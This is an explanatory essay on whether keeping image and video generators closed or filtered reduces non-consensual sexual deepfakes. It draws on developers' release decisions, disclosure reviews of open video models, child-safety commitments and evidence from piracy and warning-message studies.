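# Does Withholding Image Generators Prevent Sexual Deepfakes?

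## What it means to withhold an image generator, and what would count as success

An image generator is an AI model that makes pictures from a written description, or alters a photograph in response to one. Some developers have kept a generator to themselves, delayed its release, or offered it only through a filtered service on their own computers, partly because people use these tools to make sexual pictures of others without consent. Withholding a generator, in the broad sense, includes all of these choices, as well as publishing a model that cannot make sexual images. Developers of video generators now face the same choices.

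This abuse is usually called non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for images of real, identifiable adults. Sexual images of children are a separate category, child sexual abuse material (CSAM), for which consent is irrelevant. Some legal definitions of CSAM include images of children who do not exist. The law and the data differ between the two categories, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

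### How a generator learns and what it combines

Training starts with a collection of captioned pictures, often billions. The developer adds random noise to the pictures and trains a network to remove it, using the captions as a guide. Over many rounds, this adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until they capture what things look like and which words go with them.

A user types a description, called the prompt. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) represents image generation as x = M(p, z), where the model M takes a prompt p and random noise z and returns an image x. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and a second network uses those numbers to remove the noise step by step until a compressed image remains. A decoder then expands it into the finished image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach,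 Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this compression, which reduced the computing power such models need. A graphics processor can now generate an image in seconds.

The ability that matters most for sexual deepfakes is drawing things together that the generator has never seen together. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied this ability with simple artificial images in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. Their models learned separate concepts and then produced combinations absent from the training data. Skill at combining concepts depended on the product of the skills at each one, so a model that was poor at one concept was poor at the combination.

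Making a sexual deepfake combines two abilities. One is drawing naked bodies, which a model learns from sexual images in its training data, and the other is reproducing a particular face. Both have ordinary uses, such as figure drawing and portraits, but a model with both can depict someone nude who never posed for such a picture. The two abilities can also be in separate files. Mai and colleagues describe cases in which a general editing model and an add-on representing one individual are each harmless alone but harmful together.

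A model may have learned a well-known actor's face from its original training data. Anyone else's likeness has to be added, which can be done by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new images. *DreamBooth* (2022) showed that three to five pictures of a subject were enough, though its demonstrations used animals and objects. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) write that abuse spread from celebrities to private individuals when this and similar techniques arrived.

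A developer can try to prevent sexual deepfakes by removing a generator's ability to depict either people or sexual content. Few users want a generator that cannot draw people, so developers usually try to remove sexual content.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's computers. Users send requests and receive images, and the developer can refuse requests, check images before sending them, keep records and close accounts. If someone finds a fault, the developer can fix it once for all users.

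Publishing the weights ends all of this, because anyone who has the file can copy it, run it in private and train it further. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that users can disable the filters a developer ships alongside an open model, since these are separate software. It adds that safeguards inside the model are harder to remove, but that enough further training will undo them, so the most a developer can hope for is to make tampering laborious. The developer also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. In April 2025, after outside evaluators found that an update had made the hosted GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users download more than three million times a month.

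Policing models after release is no easier than recalling them. Mai and colleagues list the signals that remain once a model is in circulation: download counts, declared links between models, and the sample images that uploaders attach. Uploaders can falsify much of this information, and it disappears when models move to private channels. Hosting platforms can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of evidence on AI risks, regards this as a significant barrier for many casual users, meaning people who give up when a tool refuses or takes effort. Determined users generally find another copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes tools for tracing harmful models, on the grounds that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public.

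*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release from access, since an open model is of little use to someone without the hardware or skill to run it. Other people can provide that access. Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain that runs from the developer through distribution platforms to hobbyists who modify the model, and then to nudify services, which are websites, apps and bots that turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The customers of these services may never have heard of the underlying model, and the model's developer has no dealings with them.

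### The range of release choices

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels of release: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available to other software through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. The more open the release, the more thoroughly outsiders can study and audit the system, and the harder it is for the developer to control misuse. The scale covers access to a model but not what the model can draw. For sexual deepfakes, both matter equally, so the options differ slightly from Solaiman's six levels.

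| Choice | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Nothing; they may not know that the model exists | Everything about the model |
| Paper only | Read about the method and look at selected samples | The model, but not what rivals build from the paper |
| Invited testers | Send requests by invitation | Who gets in, for what purpose and for how long |
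| Filtered hosted access | Send requests through a website, app or programming interface | Filters, records, usage limits, bans, repairs and shutdown |
| Open weights without the sexual ability | Download the model, run it privately and retrain it | What the model learned before publication |
| Full open weights | The same, with the sexual ability already present | Licence terms, which are hard to enforce |

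Limits on access to a model do not always hold. A published paper helps other laboratories reproduce a model even when its developer keeps it closed, as Google did with Imagen in 2022. Invited testers can share their passwords, or the weights if they have them. Staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps and looks for misuse before each one, works only if people can't get the model ahead of schedule. OpenAI managed this with the language model GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four sizes over nine months, but the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its hosted release began.

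Hosting an image generator gives its developer ways to control how people use it, but does not guarantee that the developer will use those controls well. In December 2025, X users made thousands of sexualised images of women and girls with Grok, a hosted system.

Releasing open weights without the sexual ability is the unusual case in the table, because the developer gives up all control after publication and relies on limiting what the model can do beforehand. The main technique is training-data filtering, which removes sexual images from the dataset before training starts. How long the model remains without the ability depends on how hard it is for others to add it by fine-tuning.

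### Fakes before 2022, and the harm they do

Sexual fakes are much older than image generators. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, trace them from darkroom composites to image-editing software such as Photoshop, both of which took skill and time. People began using AI to make them in 2017. That December, according to Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Reddit users were making nude pictures of female celebrities with face-swapping software, which places one person's face on existing images of someone else's body. The forum for these pictures had more than 90,000 subscribers. Reddit banned it in February 2018, and many of its members moved to a dedicated site.

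Nudify apps removed the need for skill. DeepNude, an app that appeared in June 2019, replaced the clothes in a photograph of a woman with an invented naked body. It could not do the same for men, because its maker had trained it only on images of women. Ding and colleagues put its active users at over 95,000. Mic's *An app that makes deepfake nudes was shut down by its creator* recounts that the creator withdrew it on 27 June, explaining that if 500,000 people used it "the probability that people will misuse it is too high", and conceded that copies would circulate. The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019) found people sharing cracked copies within days, while some developers were reverse-engineering the program to build improved versions. That July, Poynter (2019) described a 27-year-old woman in Singapore who had found a picture of herself, taken months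 before, on a sex forum, altered so that she appeared naked instead of clothed. The app's code was still available from a popular code-hosting site.

Researchers disagree about how much the newer generators added to the problem. Kamachee and colleagues treat 2022 as a threshold because earlier tools were slow, required expertise or produced unconvincing results. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, stress continuity. They say open-source face-swapping and undressing models dating back to 2017 support nearly 200 programs that let people without technical skill make such images in minutes. The two accounts are compatible if realism matters less to the harm than one might suppose, as Ding and Suresh argue. Many of the images they discuss are visibly fake, and some are even labeled as fake, but the people shown still suffer mental and physical harm, damaged reputations,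 financial costs and broken relationships.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro add extortion, harassment and stalking to the harms, because people who post the pictures often include identifying details. Most victims are women and girls, and some withdraw from online life. An "AI-generated" label protects viewers from deception, which is only part of the harm.

### Four tests of whether withholding works

People who say that withholding works, or that it does not, may have quite different results in mind. Four are worth keeping apart.

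A decision passes the own-tool test if people do not use the developer's model for abuse, whether in its original form or as an altered copy. Developers have more control over this result than any other. A model kept in-house passes automatically, and a hosted model passes if its filters and bans prevent abuse. With open weights, the test is harder to pass and also harder to apply, because private use is mostly hidden.

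Withholding passes the delay test if one developer's restraint makes a tool of similar ability reach the public later than it otherwise would have. A delay of two years might give lawmakers and schools time to prepare, but two weeks would be too short to help them. Whether there is a delay, and how long it lasts, depends mostly on how many other developers are close to having a similar tool and what they intend to do with it.

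The total-harm test matters most to the people in the pictures. It measures whether there are fewer images, and fewer people harmed, across all tools. The two counts can change independently, since one person may make a thousand images of a single victim. Displacement, the movement of misuse from a closed tool to another one, can cancel a developer's success entirely, but some of the gain remains if casual users give up instead of moving. For a developer deciding whether to release a generator, the related measure is marginal risk, the harm that the release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that small additions can accumulate into a large one, so a series of releases may do serious damage even if each developer's contribution is minor.

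Total harm is also the hardest result to measure. In one survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made non-consensual intimate images of them. Most other evidence comes from incident databases, which miss incidents that victims and institutions are reluctant to report. Even a perfect count would have to be compared with what would have happened without the restriction. Because tools improve every year, the total could rise even if the restriction slowed its growth.

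Finally, a decision passes the example test if other developers adopt similar limits or lawmakers turn them into rules. A restriction that achieves little by itself might achieve much more this way, though a rival may equally see a chance to gain customers.

DeepNude's withdrawal failed even the own-tool test, because copies of the app itself kept circulating. A company that hosts its generator on its own servers can do better on that test without reducing the total number of sexual deepfakes. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 behind filters from its release in April 2022, and Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make NCII of particular people at scale. But from that August, anyone it refused could download Stable Diffusion, another developer's model, and the number of such images grew as people used that model.

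## How developers decide, according to their own documents

Like OpenAI, Google restricted its image generators in 2022. It announced three systems that year for turning written descriptions into pictures or video, and at first released none of them. Its researchers gave their reasons in the papers and web pages that introduced the systems. Outsiders learn about such decisions mostly from documents like these, developers' policies and public statements, and occasional leaks to the press. Because developers choose what goes into their own documents, the documents are more reliable evidence of what a company did than of why it did so.

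### Google's reasons in 2022

In May 2022, Google introduced the image generator Imagen in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*. The researchers gave four reasons for not releasing the code or a public demonstration. People could use such a model for harassment or to spread misinformation. Its training data included LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web, in which an audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Small internal tests showed that Imagen tended to produce people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. It was also worse at drawing people than at drawing other things. When raters compared its pictures with real photographs, they judged Imagen's more realistic 39.2% of the time, and 43.6% once the researchers left out pictures of people.

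The researchers did not mention sexual deepfakes by name in explaining the decision. Their closest reference was to "harassment", for which they cited a law review article on deepfakes and free speech. Imagen's difficulty drawing people is an odd safety reason for withholding it, since a model that draws people badly is a poor tool for making deepfakes. Better training would remove this reason but make misuse a more serious worry.

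The paper set no test that Imagen had to pass before release. The researchers promised to explore a "framework for responsible externalization" that would balance the value of outside audits against the risks of unrestricted access. They also wrote that developers had to deal with the problems in the data before building such models into products.

A month later Google described Parti, a model with 20 billion weights, in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022). Here the researchers did discuss deepfakes, and they proposed marking every picture with an invisible watermark so that anyone could check whether it came from Parti. They conceded that watermarks might reduce disinformation but would not stop the harm to people depicted without their consent.

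Parti's history also shows how a decision to improve image quality can give a model the ability to make sexual images. Google had filtered the main training data heavily to keep out sexual and other unsuitable images. The team then fine-tuned the model on data that included LAION-400M. This improved its images but led it to produce unsuitable ones in some contexts. The researchers kept the fine-tuned model but decided not to release the models, code or data "at this time". They wrote that nobody should use the model to generate images of people, and they often used animals instead of people in their own examples. They said they would next work on measuring bias and on filtering prompts and finished images.

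By October, when Google announced Imagen Video, a generator of clips about five seconds long, the company had tried such filters. Google Research's *Imagen Video* reports that in internal trials, filters on prompts and finished videos removed much of the explicit and violent content. Social biases and stereotypes remained because they are harder to detect, and Google said it would not release the model or its source code "until these concerns are mitigated". The Decoder reported that Meta had given similar reasons for holding back its own video generator.

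Google later offered newer versions of Imagen and a video generator, Veo, as hosted services. Kamachee and colleagues count Veo among the systems that can now produce convincing photorealistic video. The move from no release to hosted access fits the Parti researchers' plan to work on filters, because filters need a hosted model. It is harder to judge whether Google met its own conditions, because it never said how much bias would be acceptable or how it would measure the improvement.

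OpenAI had tried a different compromise in December 2021 with GLIDE, an earlier image generator. According to *GLIDE* (2021), the full system had 3.5 billion weights, but the company released only a smaller model trained on filtered data. It hoped to guard against misuse while giving other researchers a model to study. Google gave outside researchers no such access to its three models.

### Microsoft's talking faces

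In April 2024 Microsoft announced VASA-1, which turns a voice recording and one photograph of a face into a video of that face speaking. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported in *VASA-1* that it worked in real time on a desktop computer with a single high-end graphics card. They named impersonation as the risk. The system showed people only down to the torso, so the decision about its release was not about sexual images. But sexual deepfakes also need the ability to put a real person's face into a new video.

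Microsoft said on its project page, which Biometric Update quoted, that it would not release a demonstration, a product, a programming interface or further implementation details until it was certain that people would use the technology responsibly and in line with proper regulations. No developer could literally meet that condition, because nobody can be certain how the public will use a tool.

Meta had set a more practical condition for releasing a speech generator, one that researchers can measure. The Stack reported that Meta would withhold the generator until synthetic speech became easier to detect. VASA-1 might have done well under a similar condition. Xu and colleagues trained a detector that distinguished its videos from real ones with 97.8% accuracy, though the figure comes from the developer's own test.

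Microsoft kept the model in-house but published a paper that described the design at length and gave the training times, about seven days for one part and three for another. The first part needed only a workstation with four graphics processors. When the team trained the second part on a tenth of the data, the system still matched lips and head movements to speech better than the three earlier systems in the comparison. A competent rival would have needed some months of work but not a large budget, so withholding the model probably did little to delay others.

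Seventeen months later, in September 2025, Microsoft began testing the technology in a product called Copilot Portraits, which adds an animated face to voice conversations with its AI assistant. Gülen (2025), in *Microsoft Copilot tests portraits using VASA-1 AI*, reported that the product ran on VASA-1. According to Microsoft's *Introducing a more immersive chat experience with Copilot Portraits*, users must be at least 18 and choose from 40 stylised portraits that do not look like photographs. Microsoft also limits how long they can talk in each session and each day. It opened the test to a limited group in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and planned to gather feedback before expanding it.

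Microsoft left out the feature that made VASA-1 dangerous, so it did not have to be certain about its users. Someone who can choose only from a fixed set of drawn faces cannot animate a photograph of a classmate. This kind of limit is more dependable than a filter because the company does not have to recognise a harmful request to stop it.

### From tests to a decision

Microsoft has published more about its general procedure than about the VASA-1 decision. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* collects developers' accounts of how they manage risk. Microsoft's entry lists threat modelling (working out who might misuse a system and how), red teaming (testers trying to make the system misbehave), impact assessments, customer feedback, outside research and lessons from earlier incidents. Microsoft says it uses the findings when choosing safeguards and deciding whether a model is suitable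 for a given use. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* also covers a separate programme for sensitive uses and emerging technologies.

Together with Google's papers, these accounts suggest a rough order of events:

1. The developer examines the training data, or relies on someone else's audit of it.
2. Testers look for harmful outputs, and engineers try filters on prompts and results.
3. Managers choose a level of access, from none to a small trial or a public service.
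4. If the model is hosted, the company watches how people use it and adjusts the limits.

OpenAI followed much the same order with DALL-E 2, using outside testers and filters before release and suspending suspicious accounts afterwards.

The documents are least informative about the third step. Developers list the tests and announce the decision, but rarely explain what result would have changed it. A developer could, for example, publish how often testers succeeded in getting a nude picture of a real person, and the success rate above which it would postpone a launch. Outsiders could then see whether the company had kept to its limit.

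It is also unclear who can stop a release. The Imagen paper thanks three colleagues for help with responsible AI practices but does not explain what authority they had. OpenAI's recent history reveals more, mainly because a disagreement inside the company became public.

### OpenAI's changing rules

When OpenAI added image generation to ChatGPT through its GPT-4o model in March 2025, it also relaxed its rules. Joanne Jang (2025), who led the company's work on model behaviour, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was moving from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a narrower aim of preventing real-world harm.

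Jang argued that employees of an AI company should not decide what other people may create, and that users regularly find good uses the staff never imagined. Broad restrictions feel safest to a developer, but they prevent jokes, ideas and small pleasures that nobody counts because they never exist. Jang thought it was a mistake to require a justification for such everyday benefits against hypothetical worst cases, and said that more precise technical controls had made narrower rules practical.

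OpenAI based its new rules on this reasoning. It stopped deciding which public figures were important enough to protect and created an opt-out list for anyone its models could depict. It became more willing to alter a person's appearance on request, for example by making someone look heavier, because refusing had implied that the trait was offensive. It no longer favoured a complete ban on hate symbols, which have educational uses. It chose stricter protections for people under 18.

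Jang's argument works best where the likely harm is offence. Jang did not discuss sexual images of real people, and the reasoning fits them poorly, because the person harmed is usually not the user and does not benefit from the picture. The opt-out list is also weak protection for someone like a student, who is unlikely to know to use it, though a film star's agent may. Anyone who already has a photograph of the student does not need a model that can already depict her. Still, relaxing the rules on satire or hate symbols does not by itself relax the rules on nudity.

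In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a feature for sexual content that became known as "adult mode". The Next Web, drawing on Financial Times reporting, recounts in *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) that OpenAI planned to launch the feature that December, postponed it to the first quarter of 2026, and shelved it indefinitely in March.

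Adult mode concerned text. Altman's announcement was about sexually explicit conversations, the company later spoke of "sexually explicit chats", and The Next Web mentions no plan for sexual pictures. The episode is little evidence of whether OpenAI would ever let people generate sexual images, but it shows how the company made a decision about sexual material.

Two of the problems were technical. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found it harder than expected to make them produce it reliably. Models trained on data that included sexual material also described illegal acts, including incest and bestiality, and filters did not remove these well. The other problem was keeping children out. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages with AI instead of checking identity documents, and internal tests found an error rate of about 10%. If that rate were the same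 for all ages, the software would treat about 100,000 of every million under-18s as adults.

OpenAI's advisers warned instead that erotic conversations could lead people into unhealthy emotional attachments, and one said that ChatGPT might become a "sexy suicide coach". The company was already facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Some employees doubted that the project suited OpenAI's mission. Investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", and The Next Web suggested that this objection may have been decisive.

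OpenAI said it would study the long-term effects of such conversations before deciding. By September 2026 it still had no launch date, and ChatGPT's existing limits on erotic content remained in force, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

### How little developers of open video models disclose

In a review that first appeared in December 2025, Kamachee and colleagues found that developers who publish a model's weights explain very little about their precautions. These developers cannot withdraw the weights once they are published, which is arguably a reason to explain their precautions more fully. OpenAI, by contrast, could shelve adult mode, and could have withdrawn it after a launch.

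The researchers chose ten families of open-weight video models, each with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They searched the developers' technical reports and licences for five precautions against sexual misuse, and wrote to the developers for more information. No developer reported a staged release, or safeguards added after the main training to suppress sexual content or resist tampering. The table shows their findings on the other three precautions.

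| Model | Filtering sexual images from training data | Testing for sexual content | Licence terms against NCII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | One sentence | Nothing reported | None |
| Stable Video Diffusion | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | Two sections |
| HunyuanVideo | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | One bullet point |
| LTX-Video | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | None |
| SeedVR2 | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | None |
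| CogVideoX | Confirmed by email, without details | Confirmed by email, without details | None |
| AnimateDiff-Lightning | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | Two bullet points |
| Stable Virtual Camera | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | Two sections |
| Cosmos | Nothing reported | At least a paragraph, including CSAM | One sentence |
| Mochi 1 | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | None |

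The most common precaution was a licence term, which takes little effort to write and is hard to enforce. Developers reported no precautions for three of the models. Only the report on Cosmos, Nvidia's model, described tests for sexual content. No developer mentioned testing what its model could do after further training, although much of the abuse involves models that users have altered in this way.

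The technical report for Wan, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, states that the developers scored all the training data for sexual content and filtered it, but gives no further details. Wan nevertheless became the most popular of the ten among people making sexual videos. The filter may have missed a great deal, or users may have added the ability to make sexual content afterwards, and the report is too brief for an outsider to tell which. Kamachee and colleagues asked Alibaba for details and received no reply. The only answer to any of their enquiries was the brief email about CogVideoX.

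A developer that reports no precautions may still have taken some. The researchers read only reports available in English, and some of the developers are based in countries where English is not an official language. But if a developer doesn't explain a precaution, other developers can't copy it and researchers can't find out whether it worked.

Google's researchers wrote more about the risks of models they withheld than most of these developers wrote about models they gave away. Custom may explain part of this difference. Other scientists expect to see code and may ask why a company withheld it, but few people demand that a company justify sharing its work.

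### Commitments on child safety

On child safety, developers have at least made joint promises. In April 2024, ten companies made a set of commitments announced by Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit concerned with responsible technology. The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI and Civitai, a site where people share image and video models.

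In the commitments, companies agreed to remove CSAM from their training data and report it to the authorities. They also agreed to address the risk that a model trained on both pictures of children and adult sexual content might combine them into CSAM. They would test models for child safety before release, and afterwards try to keep their services from spreading tools for abuse.

The companies also promised to publish their progress, and what has appeared since is mostly their own accounts. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, from November 2026, announces a new tool for detecting CSAM, practical guidance for other developers and support for police investigators. It also describes messages that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. These measures may well be useful, and other companies can adopt some of them. The list is evidence of effort,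 but judging the effect would require knowing how many attempts to make CSAM succeeded, and a company can count only the attempts it detects.

The review of video models by Kamachee and colleagues offers a small independent check on the commitments. Stability AI made them in 2024 and released Stable Virtual Camera the following year. The model's licence forbids NCII, but the reviewers found no mention in its technical report of filtering sexual images from the training data or testing for sexual content. The company may have done both, but readers can't tell from the report whether it kept its commitments.

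The commitments also cover only children, so a company can honour all of them and still publish a model that makes sexual images of adults without their consent.

### Why a stated reason does not prove a motive

Concerns about safety, reputation, legal exposure and cost usually favor the same decision. A company that releases an image generator trained partly on pornography may contribute to harassment, but it also risks bad publicity and lawsuits and has to pay for the computers. Google's researchers may have withheld Imagen because they sincerely wanted to prevent harm, but executives who cared only about the company's reputation could have made the same choice. Withholding Imagen also did little to hinder the project, because the researchers' stated aim was to advance research, and products were largely outside its scope.

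Cases where these considerations conflict are more revealing. In the same week that OpenAI shelved adult mode, it announced that it would close Sora, its video generator, which used a lot of computing power relative to its revenue. The Next Web reported this as a commercial decision, but it ended Sora's use for deepfakes as completely as a safety decision would have. The reason for shelving adult mode is less clear, because the advisers' concerns about mental health and the investors' concerns about reputation both favoured doing so.

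But commercial and legal pressure does not always lead to restraint. xAI, which makes Grok, faced many of the same risks and deliberately allowed its video generator to produce sexual content. Civitai banned models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses in May 2025, a year after making the child-safety commitments. Kamachee and colleagues say the ban followed new regulations and pressure from payment companies.

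A decision that disadvantages the developer is better evidence of concern than a statement. Microsoft excluded realistic faces and users' own photographs when it released Copilot Portraits, though both would probably have made the product more appealing. Microsoft's motive is still uncertain, because a scandal over fake videos would have harmed the company far more than leaving out these features.

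A developer's motive for withholding an image generator helps predict what it will do next, though it makes no immediate difference to the people shown in deepfakes. A company that withholds a generator because it is expensive to run may release it when computing becomes cheaper, and one that fears lawsuits may change course once the law is clear. A company mainly concerned about harm has less reason to change its mind in either case.

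A developer's documents are also weak evidence that its safeguards work. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews technology for families, tested the teenage version of ChatGPT and found that the protections OpenAI had described did not work as promised. Common Sense Media could run this test because the product was public, whereas nobody outside Google could have run a similar test on Imagen in May 2022 without the company's permission.

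## The arguments for and against withholding

Withholding an image generator may not change the number of people harmed, even if the developer has good motives and working safeguards. The effect depends largely on what other developers and would-be users do next. Much of the disagreement about withholding is therefore about how they will respond, though some is about values, such as how much open research or free expression is worth.

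### Someone else will release it

One objection to withholding is that it is futile because several developers can build a similarly capable generator, at least one of them will publish it, and users can easily switch to it. If so, a developer that withholds its model gives up the benefits of release without preventing any sexual deepfakes. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They argue that safeguards on new video models still have value even though people can already download Wan and Stable Video Diffusion.

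The argument works best when an equivalent model is already public. A developer still has something to withhold if its new model is more realistic or easier to use than earlier ones. If no equivalent exists yet, the argument relies on a prediction that someone else will release one, and developers who act on that prediction can make it come true. Five companies may each publish a model because they expect one of the others to, even if none of them would have gone first. Kamachee and colleagues call the argument "a pretext to race to the bottom".

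Even when an equivalent is certain to appear, it matters when it appears. In *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* (2022), Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argued that delay gives regulation time to catch up, and that the few companies able to develop such tools first are a natural place to apply pressure.

Delay helps most if somebody uses the time to prepare protections, but governments often act only after a scandal. When they wait for one, withholding postpones the law along with the abuse. It still spares the people who would have been victims in the meantime, but later victims are no better protected.

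The number of capable developers also grows, as the ten popular families of open video models show. The first developers speed this up when they publish their methods, and even from an announcement, rivals learn that such a model is possible. The bottleneck argument is therefore most convincing for a company that is well ahead of the others and keeps its methods secret, though many researchers would dislike that secrecy.

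Kamachee and colleagues also argue that the first widely available tools set norms by shaping what users expect and what other developers build. Their example is LAION-5B, a much larger successor to the LAION-400M dataset, released in March 2022. A researcher found CSAM in it in December 2023, and its makers published a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had trained many models on the original, including versions of Stable Diffusion that people still use.

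This is good evidence that a careless release has lasting effects, but not that other companies copy a cautious one. OpenAI put filters on DALL-E 2, but Stability AI did not keep Stable Diffusion behind similar ones. Restraint may have more influence on lawmakers, who can point to a cautious company as proof that safeguards are practical. Kamachee and colleagues add that once safeguards are common, the law can single out people who deliberately get round them.

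### Casual users and the comparison with piracy

Another objection is that withholding does not stop determined users, who can find a different model or retrain one. Supporters mostly concede this, but their case depends on stopping casual users. Kamachee and colleagues point out that many people who make these images are teenagers with little technical skill.

They compare the problem with online piracy. Anyone willing to search can still find a free copy of most films, but making pirated copies harder to find has reduced piracy. They cite a finding that removing links to pirated works from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%.

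The figure comes from a 2023 memo for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, by Michael Smith, a professor of information systems. The memo cites *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?* (Reimers, 2016), which studied e-books whose publishers had paid companies to find pirated copies and get the links removed. The paper estimated that this protection raised sales of those e-books by more than 14%, mostly by preventing casual infringement rather than professional piracy. That supports the distinction between casual and determined users. But the study covers only one kind of product, and the 14% figure measures sales, so it doesn't show how much piracy fell.

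Smith's memo also describes a less encouraging result for a developer acting alone. When British internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, a large piracy site, its users moved to other piracy sites and legal viewing did not increase. When the providers blocked 19 sites together in 2013, and another 53 in 2014, use of legal subscription services rose by 7–12%. According to *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, the 2013 blocks raised visits to paid streaming sites by 3.5% among the lightest users of the blocked sites and by 23.6% among the heaviest. Many heavy users were evidently not determined to pirate, since they changed their habits when piracy became inconvenient enough.

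A developer that withholds a model while equivalents are available is much like the providers that blocked only The Pirate Bay. Restraint by most of the industry is more like the blocking of 19 sites. Removing a single supplier can still matter if it is dominant. When the authorities shut down Megaupload, then the world's largest site of its kind, digital revenues at three film studios rose by 6.5–8.5%, although other sites still offered the same films.

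Piracy differs from sexual abuse in ways that affect the comparison:

- **Substitutes.** Someone who cannot find a pirated film can pay for it. There is no lawful version of a fake nude of a classmate, so a person who wants one has to give up or look for another tool. Some people who only want pornography may settle for something else.
- **Repetition.** A pirate needs a new file for every film and meets the obstacle each time. Someone who downloads an open image model has to succeed only once.
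- **Severity.** One illegal download costs a publisher at most the price of a book, whereas one picture can ruin a person's reputation. A measure that misses a fifth of cases therefore leaves much more damage behind.
- **Shame and legal risk.** Most people consider sexual abuse far worse than piracy, which may make casual users quicker to give up.

The piracy measures also targeted distribution. Removing a search link is more like a search engine hiding nudify services, or a hosting platform deleting an abusive model, than like a developer declining to publish a model. The comparison shows that modest obstacles can change the behaviour of people who could get round them, but it gives no reason to expect sexual deepfakes to fall by 11–14%, or by any other particular amount.

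### Obstacles to finding sexual images

Experiments with sexual material are a closer comparison. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, published by the Australian Institute of Criminology, describes a fake website that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Researchers randomly divided 528 men aged 18 to 32 who were heading for the site into three groups. Of the men who saw no warning, 60% tried to enter, compared with 43% of those who read that sharing sexual images of people who appear to be under 18 is illegal, and 38% of those who saw the same text with an animation.

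*The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) found a larger difference with a site advertising "barely legal" pornography. Three quarters of men who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with 35–47% of those who saw one. Because the researchers assigned the warnings at random, the warnings almost certainly caused the difference. Neither result shows whether the men who turned back found similar material elsewhere.

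Evidence from real services is broader but harder to interpret. Google shows a warning above the results when someone appears to be searching for CSAM, which happens about 20 million times a month. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) studied a new version that emphasised the consequences of such searches and offered help. It reduced further searches for CSAM in the same session by 3.8 percentage points compared with the old warning. The effect compared with no warning at all could be larger. The paper also describes an earlier evaluation on Pornhub, where 82% of users who received a warning did not search for such material again in that session, though some of them would presumably have stopped anyway.

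Some users go elsewhere when a service restricts them. Chad Steel found that searches for sexual images of children fell by 67% after Google and Microsoft introduced new controls in 2013, The Independent reported. But he warned that people were still using unfiltered search engines in countries with laxer rules, such as Russia.

*Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* gives a bleaker impression. The researchers interviewed people who had committed offences involving sexual images of children. Most had never seen a warning online, and those who had closed the page or carried on regardless. But the group could not include anyone whom a warning had stopped from offending, so the interviews confirm that determined users exist without indicating how common they are.

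Users also learn from a warning, but not from a missing ability, that they may be committing a crime and that someone may be watching. If a downloaded model draws naked bodies badly, a user may take this for a technical fault. A hosted generator can display a reason when it refuses a request, so the warning experiments are more relevant to hosted access than to open models.

### What withholding costs

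Withholding a model also disadvantages people who would have used it well. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes the benefits of openness for large general-purpose AI models, including image generators. When anyone can alter a model, its developer no longer decides alone what it may produce. Companies can adapt the model without sending confidential data to an outsider, and small firms can build products without training their own model.

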